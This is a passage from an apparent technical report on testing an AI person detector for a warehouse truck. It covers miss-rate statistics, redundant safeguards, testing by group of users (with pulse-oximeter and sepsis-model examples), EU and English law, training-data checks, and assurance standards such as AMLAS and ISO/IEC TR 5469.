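Salako and Muhammad also found that if the assessor is not quite sure the test results are independent, confidence rises at first as the run without failures grows, then falls, and eventually approaches zero. This happens because even bad software can go a very long time without a failure if easy conditions tend to persist, so a long enough run reveals more about the conditions than about the software. More months in a warehouse where nobody crouches would add little, while a few weeks in a different one might add a lot. The calculations also hold only until the maker significantly changes the software or the surroundings change.

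### What testing can support, and what a second safeguard adds

Testing alone can support the truck's target of 1 miss in 1,000 encounters if the maker tests with enough different people. Testing to a limit of 1 in 10,000 is expensive but feasible for a maker with large sales. Testing to a limit of 1 in a million is not feasible before sale.

The target is fairly modest when expressed per hour. With one encounter every four hours, it allows one miss in 4,000 hours, which is 2,500 times the rate at which Butler and Finelli's "ultrareliable" class begins. Industrial standards give mixed guidance on testing for stricter targets. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding level, but notes elsewhere that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

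The maker can accept a higher miss rate from the detector by adding a second safeguard, such as a laser scanner that also stops the truck. The truck then fails to stop only if both miss the person. The chance of that is the detector's miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses in which the scanner also fails. If the scanner catches nine out of ten of the people the detector misses, the truck meets its target with a detector that misses 1 person in 100. The maker can use 299 encounters to show that the detector is within that limit.

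Multiplying the two miss rates would underestimate how often the truck fails to stop, because the detector and the scanner can miss a person for the same reason. A dark coat that blends into the shelf in the camera image also reflects less laser light, and a stack of boxes hides a crouching person from both. If each misses 1 person in 1,000 and the misses are independent, the truck fails to stop for 1 person in a million. If the scanner instead fails in a tenth of the detector's misses, the truck fails to stop for 1 person in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

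Butler and Finelli warned about the same mistake in software. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, a system that runs once a second fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in any hour could be as high as about 1 in 100. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and far more versions failed together than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli showed that for very reliable systems, proving independence by experiment takes as long as testing the whole system directly.

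A camera and a laser scanner differ more than two programs written from the same specification do, so their failures probably overlap less, but the maker should still measure the overlap. To show that the complete truck fails to stop for fewer than 1 person in 100,000, the maker would need about 300,000 encounters without a failure. It could instead use 3,688 encounters to show that the detector misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000, and another 368 to show that the scanner misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the people whom the detector misses. If neither test produces a miss, the maker can make the combined claim with at least 95 per cent confidence. The 4,056 encounters would cost about £81,000, compared with £6 million for testing the complete truck.

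The saving depends on the 368 encounters resembling the detector's misses in real use, but a maker whose detector has just passed its test without a miss has no examples to copy. The maker could collect some by running the detector in what Herd and colleagues call shadow mode, in which a component's output is logged but controls nothing. The scanner would stop the trucks. If each truck had 1,000 encounters a year, 1,000 trucks would supply a million. But if the log records an encounter only when the scanner stops the truck, it will omit any person whom both the scanner and the detector miss. Somebody would have to check samples of the video for those people.

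## Testing for different groups of users

A detector can meet its overall target and still be dangerous for some people. Suppose the truck's maker has retrained the detector, which now copes much better with people who crouch. In the warehouse where it will work, 2 per cent of encounters involve somebody who is crouching or using a wheelchair. The detector misses 2 per cent of these people, but only 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. Its overall miss rate is

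0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001 = 0.000498

or about 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate. For people who crouch or use a wheelchair it is 1 in 50, twenty times the limit. They account for 2 per cent of the encounters and 80 per cent of the misses.

A random test of 2,995 encounters would include about 60 with people from this group, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the detector would miss none of them. Sixty encounters without a miss would show only that the group's miss rate is below about 1 in 20. To show that the detector meets the target of 1 in 1,000 for this group, the maker needs 2,995 encounters with people from the group. Random testing would take about 150,000 encounters to include that many, and would cost £3 million. Recruiting people from the group and staging the encounters would cost about £60,000.

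Finding a gap this large takes far fewer encounters than proving that there is none. With 149 encounters from the group, the maker would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one miss. It could start with about 150 encounters for each group it is worried about, and run the long test only if these short tests reveal nothing.

Few developers seem to check for differences between groups of users. In the survey by Lewis and colleagues, about 6 per cent of the answers concerned bias, and fairness came up only twice.

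### Choosing the groups

The maker cannot test every kind of person separately, so it has to decide which differences matter. It can start with those that change the image, because the image is all the detector has to work with. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues ran eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. At one typical setting, the detectors missed 22 per cent of people on average. When a joint in the lower body, such as a knee, was hidden, the miss rate was 21 percentage points higher than when it was visible. The difference was 12 points for the upper body and 5 for the head. The detectors also missed people more often from the side, which is the view a truck's camera has of someone crossing its path.

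Body size also matters. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on four sets of street images and found that they missed 44 per cent of children and 24 per cent of adults. The figure for children is less certain because only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children, but all eight detectors did significantly worse on them. Children are probably harder to detect because they take up less of the picture. Few children enter warehouses, but short adults do, and detectors may miss them for the same reason.

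The results for individual detectors show why the maker should set a limit for each group instead of only comparing groups. One detector, PRNet, missed 61 per cent of children and 45 per cent of adults, a gap of 17 points. Another, Faster R-CNN, missed 26 per cent of children and 5 per cent of adults, a gap of 21 points. A child would be much safer with Faster R-CNN, even though its gap is larger. A maker could also close the gap by making its detector worse at recognising adults.

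The evidence on skin tone is less clear. Li and colleagues tested eight detectors and found almost no difference on average, though three missed people with light skin significantly more often. Their data included only 789 people labelled as dark-skinned, all from one American set of images. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports only small differences by gender or skin tone in how often a newer detector, YOLO11, found people. But Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a detector was less precise for people with darker skin in low light. These results justify neither assuming a gap in the truck's detector nor skipping the test. All these studies count people in single images, so their figures are not miss rates per encounter.

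Neither of the two pedestrian studies treats wheelchair users as a group. In *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), nine people with mobility disabilities worried that pavement robots would not navigate safely around them, because their mobility aids can make them move differently from people on foot. Participants also doubted that robots would recognise the full range of aids. A tester who put a colleague in a single manual wheelchair would learn little about powered chairs, scooters or walking frames. The maker would do better to ask people who use these aids which ones they take to work and how they move around.

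Some groups matter in testing because a missed detection is more dangerous for them. A blind worker can't see the truck coming and step aside, so the truck's detector might miss blind workers no more often than others and still put them in more danger. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), which proposes a design for smarter traffic lights, gives people with visual impairments the highest priority, ahead of people with walking impairments.

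The maker should write down its groups before the test, because afterwards it could merge a group that failed with one that passed. Even within the group in the opening example, a problem could go unnoticed. If wheelchair users make up a tenth of that group's encounters, and the detector misses 11 per cent of them but only 1 per cent of people who crouch, the group's overall miss rate is still 2 per cent.

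### When traits combine

A gap between groups may appear only under certain conditions, so a test that compares men with women only by day can miss one that appears at night. Li and colleagues found that the detectors missed about 17 per cent of men and of women by day, but 33 per cent of men and 37 per cent of women at night.

Testing every combination quickly becomes too expensive. Suppose the truck's maker distinguishes three postures (standing, crouching and sitting in a wheelchair), three shades of clothing, three directions of view and two levels of light. There are then 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations. Testing each one with 2,995 encounters would take about 162,000 encounters and cost £3.2 million.

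A balanced test is cheaper because each encounter counts towards several groups. A person in a dark coat who crouches in a dim aisle counts towards the results for dark coats, crouching and dim light. Spreading 8,985 encounters evenly over the combinations costs about £180,000 and gives 2,995 encounters to every posture, shade and direction, and more to each level of light. Each combination gets only about 166 encounters, enough to show that its miss rate is below about 1 in 56. That would probably expose a combination in which the detector fails badly, but not one whose miss rate slightly exceeds the limit.

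This test contains far more crouching people than the warehouse does, so the maker can't use its overall score as the truck's miss rate. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares the two purposes of testing to driving practice and a driving exam. An instructor repeats the hardest manoeuvres to find weaknesses, while an examiner judges performance in conditions meant to resemble ordinary driving. The same test encounters can serve both purposes if the maker then weights each group's results by its share of real encounters, as Wiesbrock did with dogs and cats.

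Some groups remain too small even with deliberate recruitment. Zhao suggests partial pooling, which uses results from other groups to steady the estimate for a small one. Suppose the maker has 100 encounters with wheelchair users and one miss, while its other groups average 1 miss in 1,000. If the method counts the other groups' results as 1,000 further encounters with one miss, the estimate is 2 misses in 1,100, or 1 in 550. If it counts them as only 100 encounters with a tenth of a miss, the estimate is about 1 in 180. The more the groups differ, the less weight the method gives to the other groups' results.

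Pooling results across groups is useful for deciding where to test next, because a single chance failure no longer makes a small group's results look very poor. It is weaker as proof of safety. A group unlike all the others most needs its own test, but pooling also makes its estimate look better without good reason, and does so more than for any other group.

Testing more groups also makes a good detector more likely to fail at least one test. A detector that misses 1 in 10,000 people in every group, a tenth of the target rate, has a 74 per cent chance of passing one test of 2,995 encounters with no miss allowed. With ten groups, its chance of passing every group's test is only 5 per cent. If the maker allows one miss per group and lengthens each test to 4,740 encounters, the chance of passing all ten rises to about 42 per cent. The maker could also plan a stricter second test for any group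 that fails.

The risk of falsely clearing a dangerous detector doesn't grow in the same way. A detector exactly at the limit for one group has a 5 per cent chance of passing that group's test, however many other groups the maker tests.

### A testing rule that asked for two people

A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, uses light to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Skin pigment absorbs light, so the reading can depend on the patient's skin tone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, long asked for tests on at least ten healthy participants, including at least two with dark skin. *Validation of a Smart Ring Oximeter in Individuals With Dark Skin Pigment* calls the inadequacy of this requirement "obvious".

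Two people can't represent everyone with dark skin, however many readings each provides. If each person's readings have a correlation of 0.2, like the volunteers' encounters in the earlier example, two people can never provide more information than ten independent readings.

Hospital data revealed a disparity that such small samples could miss. Among patients with fairly normal oximeter readings of 92 to 96 per cent, 11.7 per cent of Black patients had a true oxygen level below 88 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent of white patients. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, takes these figures from a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and warns that a hospital might discharge a patient whose low oxygen level the oximeter had missed.

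Testers could also meet the quota without including people with very dark skin, because they judged skin tone by eye. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* describes tests on 34 volunteers. The tests of all 11 devices met the FDA's quota when the researchers judged skin tone by eye, but the tests of nine fell short when they measured it with an instrument. The truck's maker could make the same mistake with "dark clothing". It should measure how much light each coat reflects instead of letting the tester decide which coats count as dark.

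In January 2025 the FDA proposed much larger tests in a draft guidance document, FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025):

| | Earlier rule | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | At least 10 | At least 150 |
| People with dark skin | At least 2 | At least a quarter in the darkest of three groups |
| How testers judge skin tone | By eye is enough | By eye against a colour chart, and by instrument |
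| Men and women | No quota in the rule above | At least 40 per cent of each in every skin-tone group |
| Difference between groups | No limit in the rule above | Less than 3.5 percentage points at low oxygen levels and 1.5 at higher ones |

The quota for men and women within each skin-tone group covers one combination of traits, sex and skin tone. The draft also calls for at least 20 paired readings per person and 3,000 in total, each comparing the oximeter with a blood sample. Its main weakness is that the participants are healthy adults, while many hospital patients have poor circulation, which also affects readings.

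The limit on differences is the most useful idea for other products. Many studies test whether the difference between groups is statistically significant, and a small study can easily find that it isn't because it has too little data. A March 2026 study of intensive-care patients by Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues, *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, did not show a skin-tone bias, but its estimates were very uncertain. Under the FDA's draft, the maker has to show with 95 per cent confidence that the difference is smaller than the limit, so having too little data counts against the maker.

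A limit also helps with false alarms. If a tester makes four independent comparisons and accepts a 5 per cent risk of error in each, there is a 19 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons. A difference over the whole range of oxygen levels was then no longer significant. One difference at low oxygen levels remained significant, but it was only 0.28 percentage points, which is far below the draft's limit of 3.5 and too small to matter.

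Each maker has to test its own oximeter, because results for one do not carry over to another. The smart ring's validation study found no cases of hidden low oxygen. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a pilot study, found almost no difference by skin tone with a laser prototype, while the difference with conventional oximeters grew as oxygen levels fell. By contrast, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, an English study of 903 intensive-care patients, found that all five oximeters it tested read too high when oxygen was low, which is an error in the dangerous direction.

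Makers have been slow to report such tests. The FDA has recommended varied skin tones since 2013, but since 2016 only a quarter of the public summaries of cleared oximeters have mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4 per cent before 2013, according to Sleep Review. A maker might have tested more people than its summary mentions, but a buyer couldn't know that. The new guidance is still a draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is a second-tier priority for the coming year, to be done if resources permit.

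Other products depend on oximeter readings. Sleep clinics use them to judge the severity of sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, found that scoring by oxygen level picked up roughly 20 per cent fewer breathing events in Black than in white participants (*Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients*, 2026). Even a sound scoring method can underestimate the illness because of the oximeter.

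### Different sites and different uses

People in the same place can also form a group. Epic, an American maker of hospital record systems, sold hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study measured how well it ranked patients with sepsis above those without, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the study examined, the model gave alerts for 18 per cent of all stays but missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis.

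Epic revised the model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. Wong and colleagues' figures therefore describe an old version at one institution. Training at each hospital may well improve the predictions, but it produces a different model at each, so a test of one no longer covers the others.

For a language model, the relevant difference between users may be what they ask. Zhao argues that such a model has no single reliability, because two people can use the same software and encounter its faults at very different rates. In one example, GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another. Someone with four tasks of the first kind for every one of the second would get right answers 84 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for someone with the reverse mix.

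People also phrase the same request in different ways. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the format of a request changed another model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That is an extreme case, and it doesn't show how often real users choose a format that lowers accuracy. But a tester who writes every question in one tidy style could overestimate how well the model works for people who write differently.

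Zhao proposes that each claim should state whose use it covers. A claim about a customer-service model might state the chance of a serious failure in one conversation about a disputed bill, for a specified group of customers. The proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has yet tested the whole method. Zhao also separates reliability from safety, since a model can make frequent but harmless mistakes. Reliability and safety are closer for the truck, because its detector exists only to prevent injuries.

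### What the law asks for

The European Union's Machinery Regulation deals with differences between people mainly in its section on ergonomics. Manufacturers must reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress, taking into account how operators vary in physical dimensions, strength and stamina. They must also adapt controls and displays to operators' "foreseeable characteristics".

These clauses may not protect the person in the truck's path. The regulation defines an operator as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. It calls anyone in a danger zone an "exposed person". An office worker who crosses the aisle in a wheelchair is therefore an exposed person, not an operator. One clause states that a machine should respond to "people" adequately and appropriately, but it applies only to machines with self-evolving behaviour, so it may not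 cover a frozen detector.

The regulation's general rules cover everybody. The manufacturer has to minimise all relevant risks, and a machine must not put people at risk in foreseeable use. But the regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability and degree of an injury, and does not specify whose probability. A manufacturer could calculate it for the average person and overlook the group with twenty times the permitted miss rate. The better reading is that a much higher risk to a foreseeable group is a separate hazardous situation, which the risk assessment has to identify.

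The AI Act is more explicit about different groups of people. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used. For machinery, these requirements will apply only through the Commission's additions to the Machinery Regulation.

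The word "representative" could still mislead a tester. A test set that matched the warehouse exactly would be representative, but only 60 of its 2,995 encounters would involve crouching people or wheelchair users, making it nearly useless for judging that group. Article 10's reference to groups of people supports including many more such encounters, but it does not specify how many. Neither law sets a maximum miss rate for a group.

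### Whether testing by group needs sensitive data

Makers may object that they can't test for different groups of users without collecting data that privacy law restricts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing special categories of personal data, including data on health and on racial or ethnic origin, unless an exception applies. A record that somebody uses a wheelchair can reveal a disability, and a record of skin tone may reveal ethnic origin.

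The objection is weaker for the truck than it first appears. Age, height, clothing and posture are not special categories. Khoshkdahan and colleagues calculated posture automatically from the positions of joints, without recording anyone's gender, age or ethnicity. The maker can often record the property that affects the camera, such as the height of somebody's head above the floor, instead of the reason for it. This may also give better information. In the study by Li and colleagues, two people labelled age and gender from the images, and they usually agreed, but they could both have been wrong.

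For staged encounters, the maker can ask volunteers for explicit consent. It should recruit them from outside its staff, because employees may not feel free to refuse. Consent is harder to get for video from customers' warehouses, where thousands of people may pass the camera.

The AI Act has an exception for that kind of problem. It originally allowed only providers of high-risk AI to process special categories of data in order to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus widened the permission in July 2026 to other AI systems and to businesses that use AI. It remains an exception, with conditions:

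- Other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough.
- The business protects the data with strong security, including pseudonyms where possible, and limits who can see it.
- It doesn't pass the data to others.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
- It records why it needed the data.

The truck's maker may not be able to rely on this directly, because only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in machinery. The conditions could also conflict with the testing duty. An inspector who wants to check the result for wheelchair users years later would need the test records, but the maker may have had to delete the data behind them. The maker can reduce this problem by keeping the counts of encounters and misses for each group, which don't have to identify anyone.

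### Whether safe on average is enough

Most workers crouch now and then, so they share the danger that comes with crouching, but a wheelchair user has the higher risk at every encounter. If the detector misses 2 per cent of wheelchair users, one who has 100 encounters a year can expect the truck to fail to stop twice a year, while a colleague who always walks upright can expect that once in 100 years. The average of 1 in 2,000 therefore understates the risk to the wheelchair user and overstates the risk to the colleague.

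The best case for using the average is that it directs money to where it prevents the most injuries. Testing for small groups can cost more than it saves. Take the fleet of 1,000 trucks and the value of preventing an injury from the earlier cost calculation, and suppose the detector misses 2 per cent of the people in a group. Suppose also that a £60,000 test for that group would lead the maker to correct the flaw completely, at no further cost.

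| Group's share of encounters | Injuries in five years without the test | Value of preventing them | Cost of the test divided by that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | £414,400 | 0.14 |
| 0.2% | 0.2 | £41,440 | 1.4 |
| 0.02% | 0.02 | £4,144 | 14 |

The test is clearly worthwhile for the group in the opening example. For a group a tenth of the size, the test costs slightly more than it saves, but the disproportion is not gross, so the maker should still run it under Edwards. For the smallest group, the maker could argue that it need not run the test, even though each encounter is equally dangerous for people in all three groups.

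English courts have faced a similar question in negligence claims. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), a garage worker with only one good eye was blinded when a metal chip flew into it. The House of Lords held that the employer owed its duty to him individually, and should have considered supplying goggles because he had more to lose than his colleagues. In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1965), a blind man fell because of a barrier that would have been adequate for sighted people. About 1 person in 500 was blind, and the House of Lords held that the board should have foreseen that a blind person might come along, and that it could have protected him without great difficulty.

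Neither case concerned section 6 of the 1974 Act, and the precautions in both were cheap. But the cases make it hard to argue that a foreseeable group is too small to consider. HSE's advice to assess the risk to a hypothetical individual, such as the person most exposed, supports the same conclusion. For the truck, that individual could be a wheelchair user who works in the aisles all day.

A duty to each person can't mean a separate test for each person, since everyone is a group of one if the tester counts enough traits. Ergonomic designers therefore often accept a cut-off. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* describes a "95% design principle", which accommodates most users and avoids excessive customisation. That may be reasonable for the height of a handle, because anyone outside the range can ask for a different one. It is a poor rule for a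 truck's brakes, because up to 1 person in 20 could be outside the range and might find out only when the truck failed to stop.

The duty can reasonably require the maker to meet the limit for every group that it can foresee and test at a proportionate cost. For smaller groups, the maker can add protection that doesn't depend on recognising a person, such as a laser scanner or a lower speed. In the opening example, a scanner would bring the group within the limit if it caught 19 out of 20 of the people the detector missed. The maker would still have to test the scanner with people who crouch or use wheelchairs, because a scan at a fixed height may pass over someone's legs or under a raised footrest.

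## Checking the training data, the training process and the hard cases

A detector that stops the truck in all 2,995 staged encounters has passed its test, but the result does not show what the detector was responding to. It may recognise people by their shape, or by something that every volunteer happened to wear, in which case it could miss somebody dressed differently. The maker can look for such weaknesses by examining the training data and the training procedure, and by testing the cases most likely to fail.

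### Models with the same score

Training usually starts from random parameter values and takes the images in random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of a common image classifier with the same data and settings, changing only the seed. On ordinary test photographs the copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

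D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification. Many models fit the training data and pass the test equally well, and the training procedure returns an arbitrary one. If everyone in the truck's training images wears a high-visibility vest, "find the vest" and "find the person" are equally good solutions.

The size of the effect depends on how the new images differ. The spread was only about twice as large on photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, and few warehouse cameras produce images as bad as the pixelated ones. A medical experiment in the same paper is more similar to the truck's situation. It compared ten versions of a model for detecting eye disease that differed only in their random starting values for the last stage of training. Their results varied more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. A truck maker that changed its camera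 supplier could have the same problem.

Later work suggests that the problem is general. According to *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), all but the simplest tasks and models are underspecified to some extent, and a model may even do well on unfamiliar data by accident.

### The high-visibility vest

Suppose the maker films its training images and stages its test in its own hall, where everyone has to wear a vest. The detector learns that a bright patch with reflective bands means a person, and gets through the test without a miss. In a customer's warehouse, 5 per cent of encounters involve somebody without a vest, such as a delivery driver or a visitor. If the detector misses one in five of these people and nobody else, its miss rate there is

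0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01

or 1 in 100. That is ten times the limit, and no amount of further testing with vests would reveal it.

A paired test of 100 encounters, costing £2,000, would show whether the detector relies on the vest. Fifty volunteers each walk the same path twice, once with a vest and once without, in random order. Suppose the truck stops for all 50 when they wear vests but fails to stop for ten of them when they don't. If the vest made no difference, each of those ten failures would be equally likely to happen with the vest or without it, and the chance of all ten happening without it would be 1 in 1,024. The tester can also hang an empty vest on a rack. If the truck stops for it, the vest can trigger the detector without a person present.

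The maker can then add images of people without vests to the training data. But *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), India's unchanged adoption of the international guidance document ISO/IEC TR 5469, warns that data added to reduce one risk can affect how the model handles others. So after retraining, the maker has to repeat its tests with crouching people and dark coats as well as the test with vests.

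Clothing has made real braking systems fail, though in the opposite direction. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests of three 2023 car models with a dummy crossing a road at night. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, like those on road workers' clothing, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow down. The Subaru Forester stopped in every run but one. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's regular night-time test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers.

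The results show that a fixed protocol with one set of clothes can miss a serious fault. IIHS does not know why the two systems failed. The strips may have confused the sensors, so the results do not prove that a model had learned to rely on the wrong feature.

### Whether the data cover the operating conditions

TR 5469 puts the problem bluntly: "What is not in the data cannot be learned." It suggests four checks, which for the truck would be:

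- whether every dangerous situation in the risk assessment appears in the data;
- whether the test data include the reasonable variations of each situation, such as different postures and lighting;
- whether there are enough varied examples of each;
- whether the detector gives stable results for scenes that a person would consider equivalent.

The maker can start by counting how many training recordings it has of each of the 54 combinations of posture, clothing, direction and light in the earlier balanced test. It should count recordings of different people, not images. If it can't get recordings of all 54 combinations, nine well-chosen ones are enough to include every pair of values, such as crouching with dark clothing and crouching with dim light. Problems that occur only when three conditions combine, such as somebody in a dark coat crouching in a dim aisle, could still go unnoticed.

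An examiner should also ask what the maker removed from the training data. Developers often delete unusual images because they look like mistakes. For example, an image of a person bent double behind a trolley might look like a bad recording. The IET guidance warns that deleting such images can remove the rare cases the model most needs.

### Who labelled the images, and how often they were wrong

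TR 5469 lists incorrect labels as one of the main causes of errors in learning. If labellers overlook people in dim aisles, the detector learns to ignore them. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) traced some of a leading detector's apparent mistakes to faulty labels. In a few cases, the detector had found people whom nobody had marked.

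Wrong labels in a test set can also hide misses. Suppose video from a customer's warehouse shows 3,006 people in the truck's path, but the labellers overlook six who blend into the shelves, and the detector misses the same six. The test then records 3,000 encounters without a miss, which suggests a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, when the actual rate in the video is about 1 in 500. Staged encounters avoid this problem because the crew knows who walked in front of the truck.

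The maker can estimate how many people its labellers overlook by having two of them label the same video separately. Suppose one finds 950 people, the other finds 940, and 900 are on both lists. Together they have found 990. If their mistakes are independent, the estimated total is 950 × 940 / 900, or about 992, so about two people are on neither list. The true number missed is probably higher, because people who are hard for one labeller to see are usually hard for the other too.

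### Whether test data leaked into training

Leakage means that information from the test set has reached the model during training, so the test partly measures memory. It can happen without dishonesty. For example, a developer might shuffle all the images from the truck's camera and put 80 per cent into the training set and 20 per cent into the test set. There is then a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) that at least one of a test image's two nearly identical neighbours is in the training set.

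The maker should therefore divide the recordings by person and site, not by image. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), which compares methods for detecting leukaemia, similarly keeps all the images from one subject on the same side of the split. An examiner can check the truck's data by comparing lists of volunteers, dates and sites, and by running a program that searches for near-duplicate images. This is easier if the maker holds all the data than if it bought a model from another company.

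### Training the detector several times

The leukaemia benchmark also trained each of its three deep-learning models with three different seeds and reported the average and the spread. The truck's maker could similarly train ten versions of its detector, each with a different seed, and run them all on the same recordings of difficult encounters. If nine versions find nearly everyone who crouches and one misses a fifth of them, the training data are not enough to determine how the detector treats people who crouch.

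Even if a maker sells only one of the ten versions, the spread across all ten is a useful guide to where to test. The other nine are irrelevant to the failure rate of the version on sale, because a fresh test of that version measures it directly.

Repeated training cannot reveal a fault that all the versions share. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped to predict cancer in the training images, so training with another seed would probably have produced a model that used them too. A vest could have the same effect if it made people easier to find in the maker's recordings. The paired test finds the problem in either case.

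### AMLAS step by step

These checks are more convincing if the maker can explain how they support its claim that the truck is safe. AMLAS, a free method from the University of York in England, organises them into an assurance case, which is a structured argument with evidence for each claim. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set it out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. It has six stages, which for the truck would work roughly as follows:

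1. Scope. The maker describes the warehouse, the detector's role and the safety requirement that the rest of the truck places on it, which is to find a person in time for the truck to stop.
2. Requirements for the model. The maker turns this into measurable requirements for performance, such as a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, and for robustness, such as meeting that limit in dim light and with a dusty lens. People who know warehouses check that the list is right.
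3. Data. The maker specifies what makes the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. It then collects three separate sets, for training, for the developers' own tests and for final verification, and records any gaps.
4. Training. The developers choose a type of model, train it and test it, and keep a log of their decisions and the reasons for them.
5. Verification. People sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on data that the developers have not seen.
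6. Deployment. The maker installs the model in the truck and tests them together. It also plans how the truck will detect and tolerate the model's mistakes.

At each stage the maker fills in a template that links a claim to its evidence. If a later stage exposes a problem, the maker returns to an earlier one. For example, if the paired test at stage 5 shows that the detector depends on vests, the maker goes back to stage 3 and adds a requirement for people without vests.

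AMLAS mainly helps an examiner see which claim lacks support. But it does not specify how many examples of crouching people are enough, or which miss rate is acceptable. A maker could complete every template with weak evidence, so the examiner still has to judge the evidence.

### What the standards ask for

TR 5469, published in 2024, is guidance with no binding requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. Deep-learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III, while the ordinary program code that runs them can be Class I. For a component that makes safety decisions automatically, like the detector, the document's example allows learning only before use, which fits a frozen model.

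The classification leaves the hardest decision to the maker. A detector belongs in Class II if suitable additional methods exist, but engineers disagree about whether they do. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a critical review of TR 5469, says that how to verify such components for safety-critical use is an open question.

Road vehicles have a more detailed document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Developers who follow it must derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage the data throughout its life, verify and validate the system, and monitor it in use. They must also build an assurance argument, as in AMLAS. The document does not apply to warehouse trucks, but Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues argue in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (2025) that most of its technical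 content is useful in other industries.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is meant to turn that report's advice into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and examples. It was still unfinished according to its latest catalogue entries, from spring 2026. The comment period on the committee draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April. In May, the German standards body DIN still listed the requirements, under the title *Artificial intelligence*, as a project. A maker planning its tests in late 2026 can therefore cite TR 5469 as guidance, but shouldn't assume its successor will be finished.

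### Rare scenes, simulation and automated search

Most encounters in a random test are easy cases. A targeted test stages a scene in which the maker suspects the detector will miss someone, such as a person carrying a large box in front of their chest. The maker can find such scenes by reading accident reports, asking warehouse staff and reviewing the detector's own mistakes. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool that groups a vision model's errors and describes what they have in common, suggests causes such as dim light, a partly hidden body, and clothing that resembles the background. In one example, it gives both a hidden body and an accidental association as the primary reason for false alarms, so its descriptions are better treated as ideas for paired tests than as findings.

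In simulation, the maker can stage scenes that would be dangerous or expensive in reality, such as somebody falling in front of a truck at full speed. The simulator also records exactly where each simulated person is, so there are no labelling mistakes. At £20 each, 100,000 real encounters would cost £2 million, while a simulator might run the same number in days.

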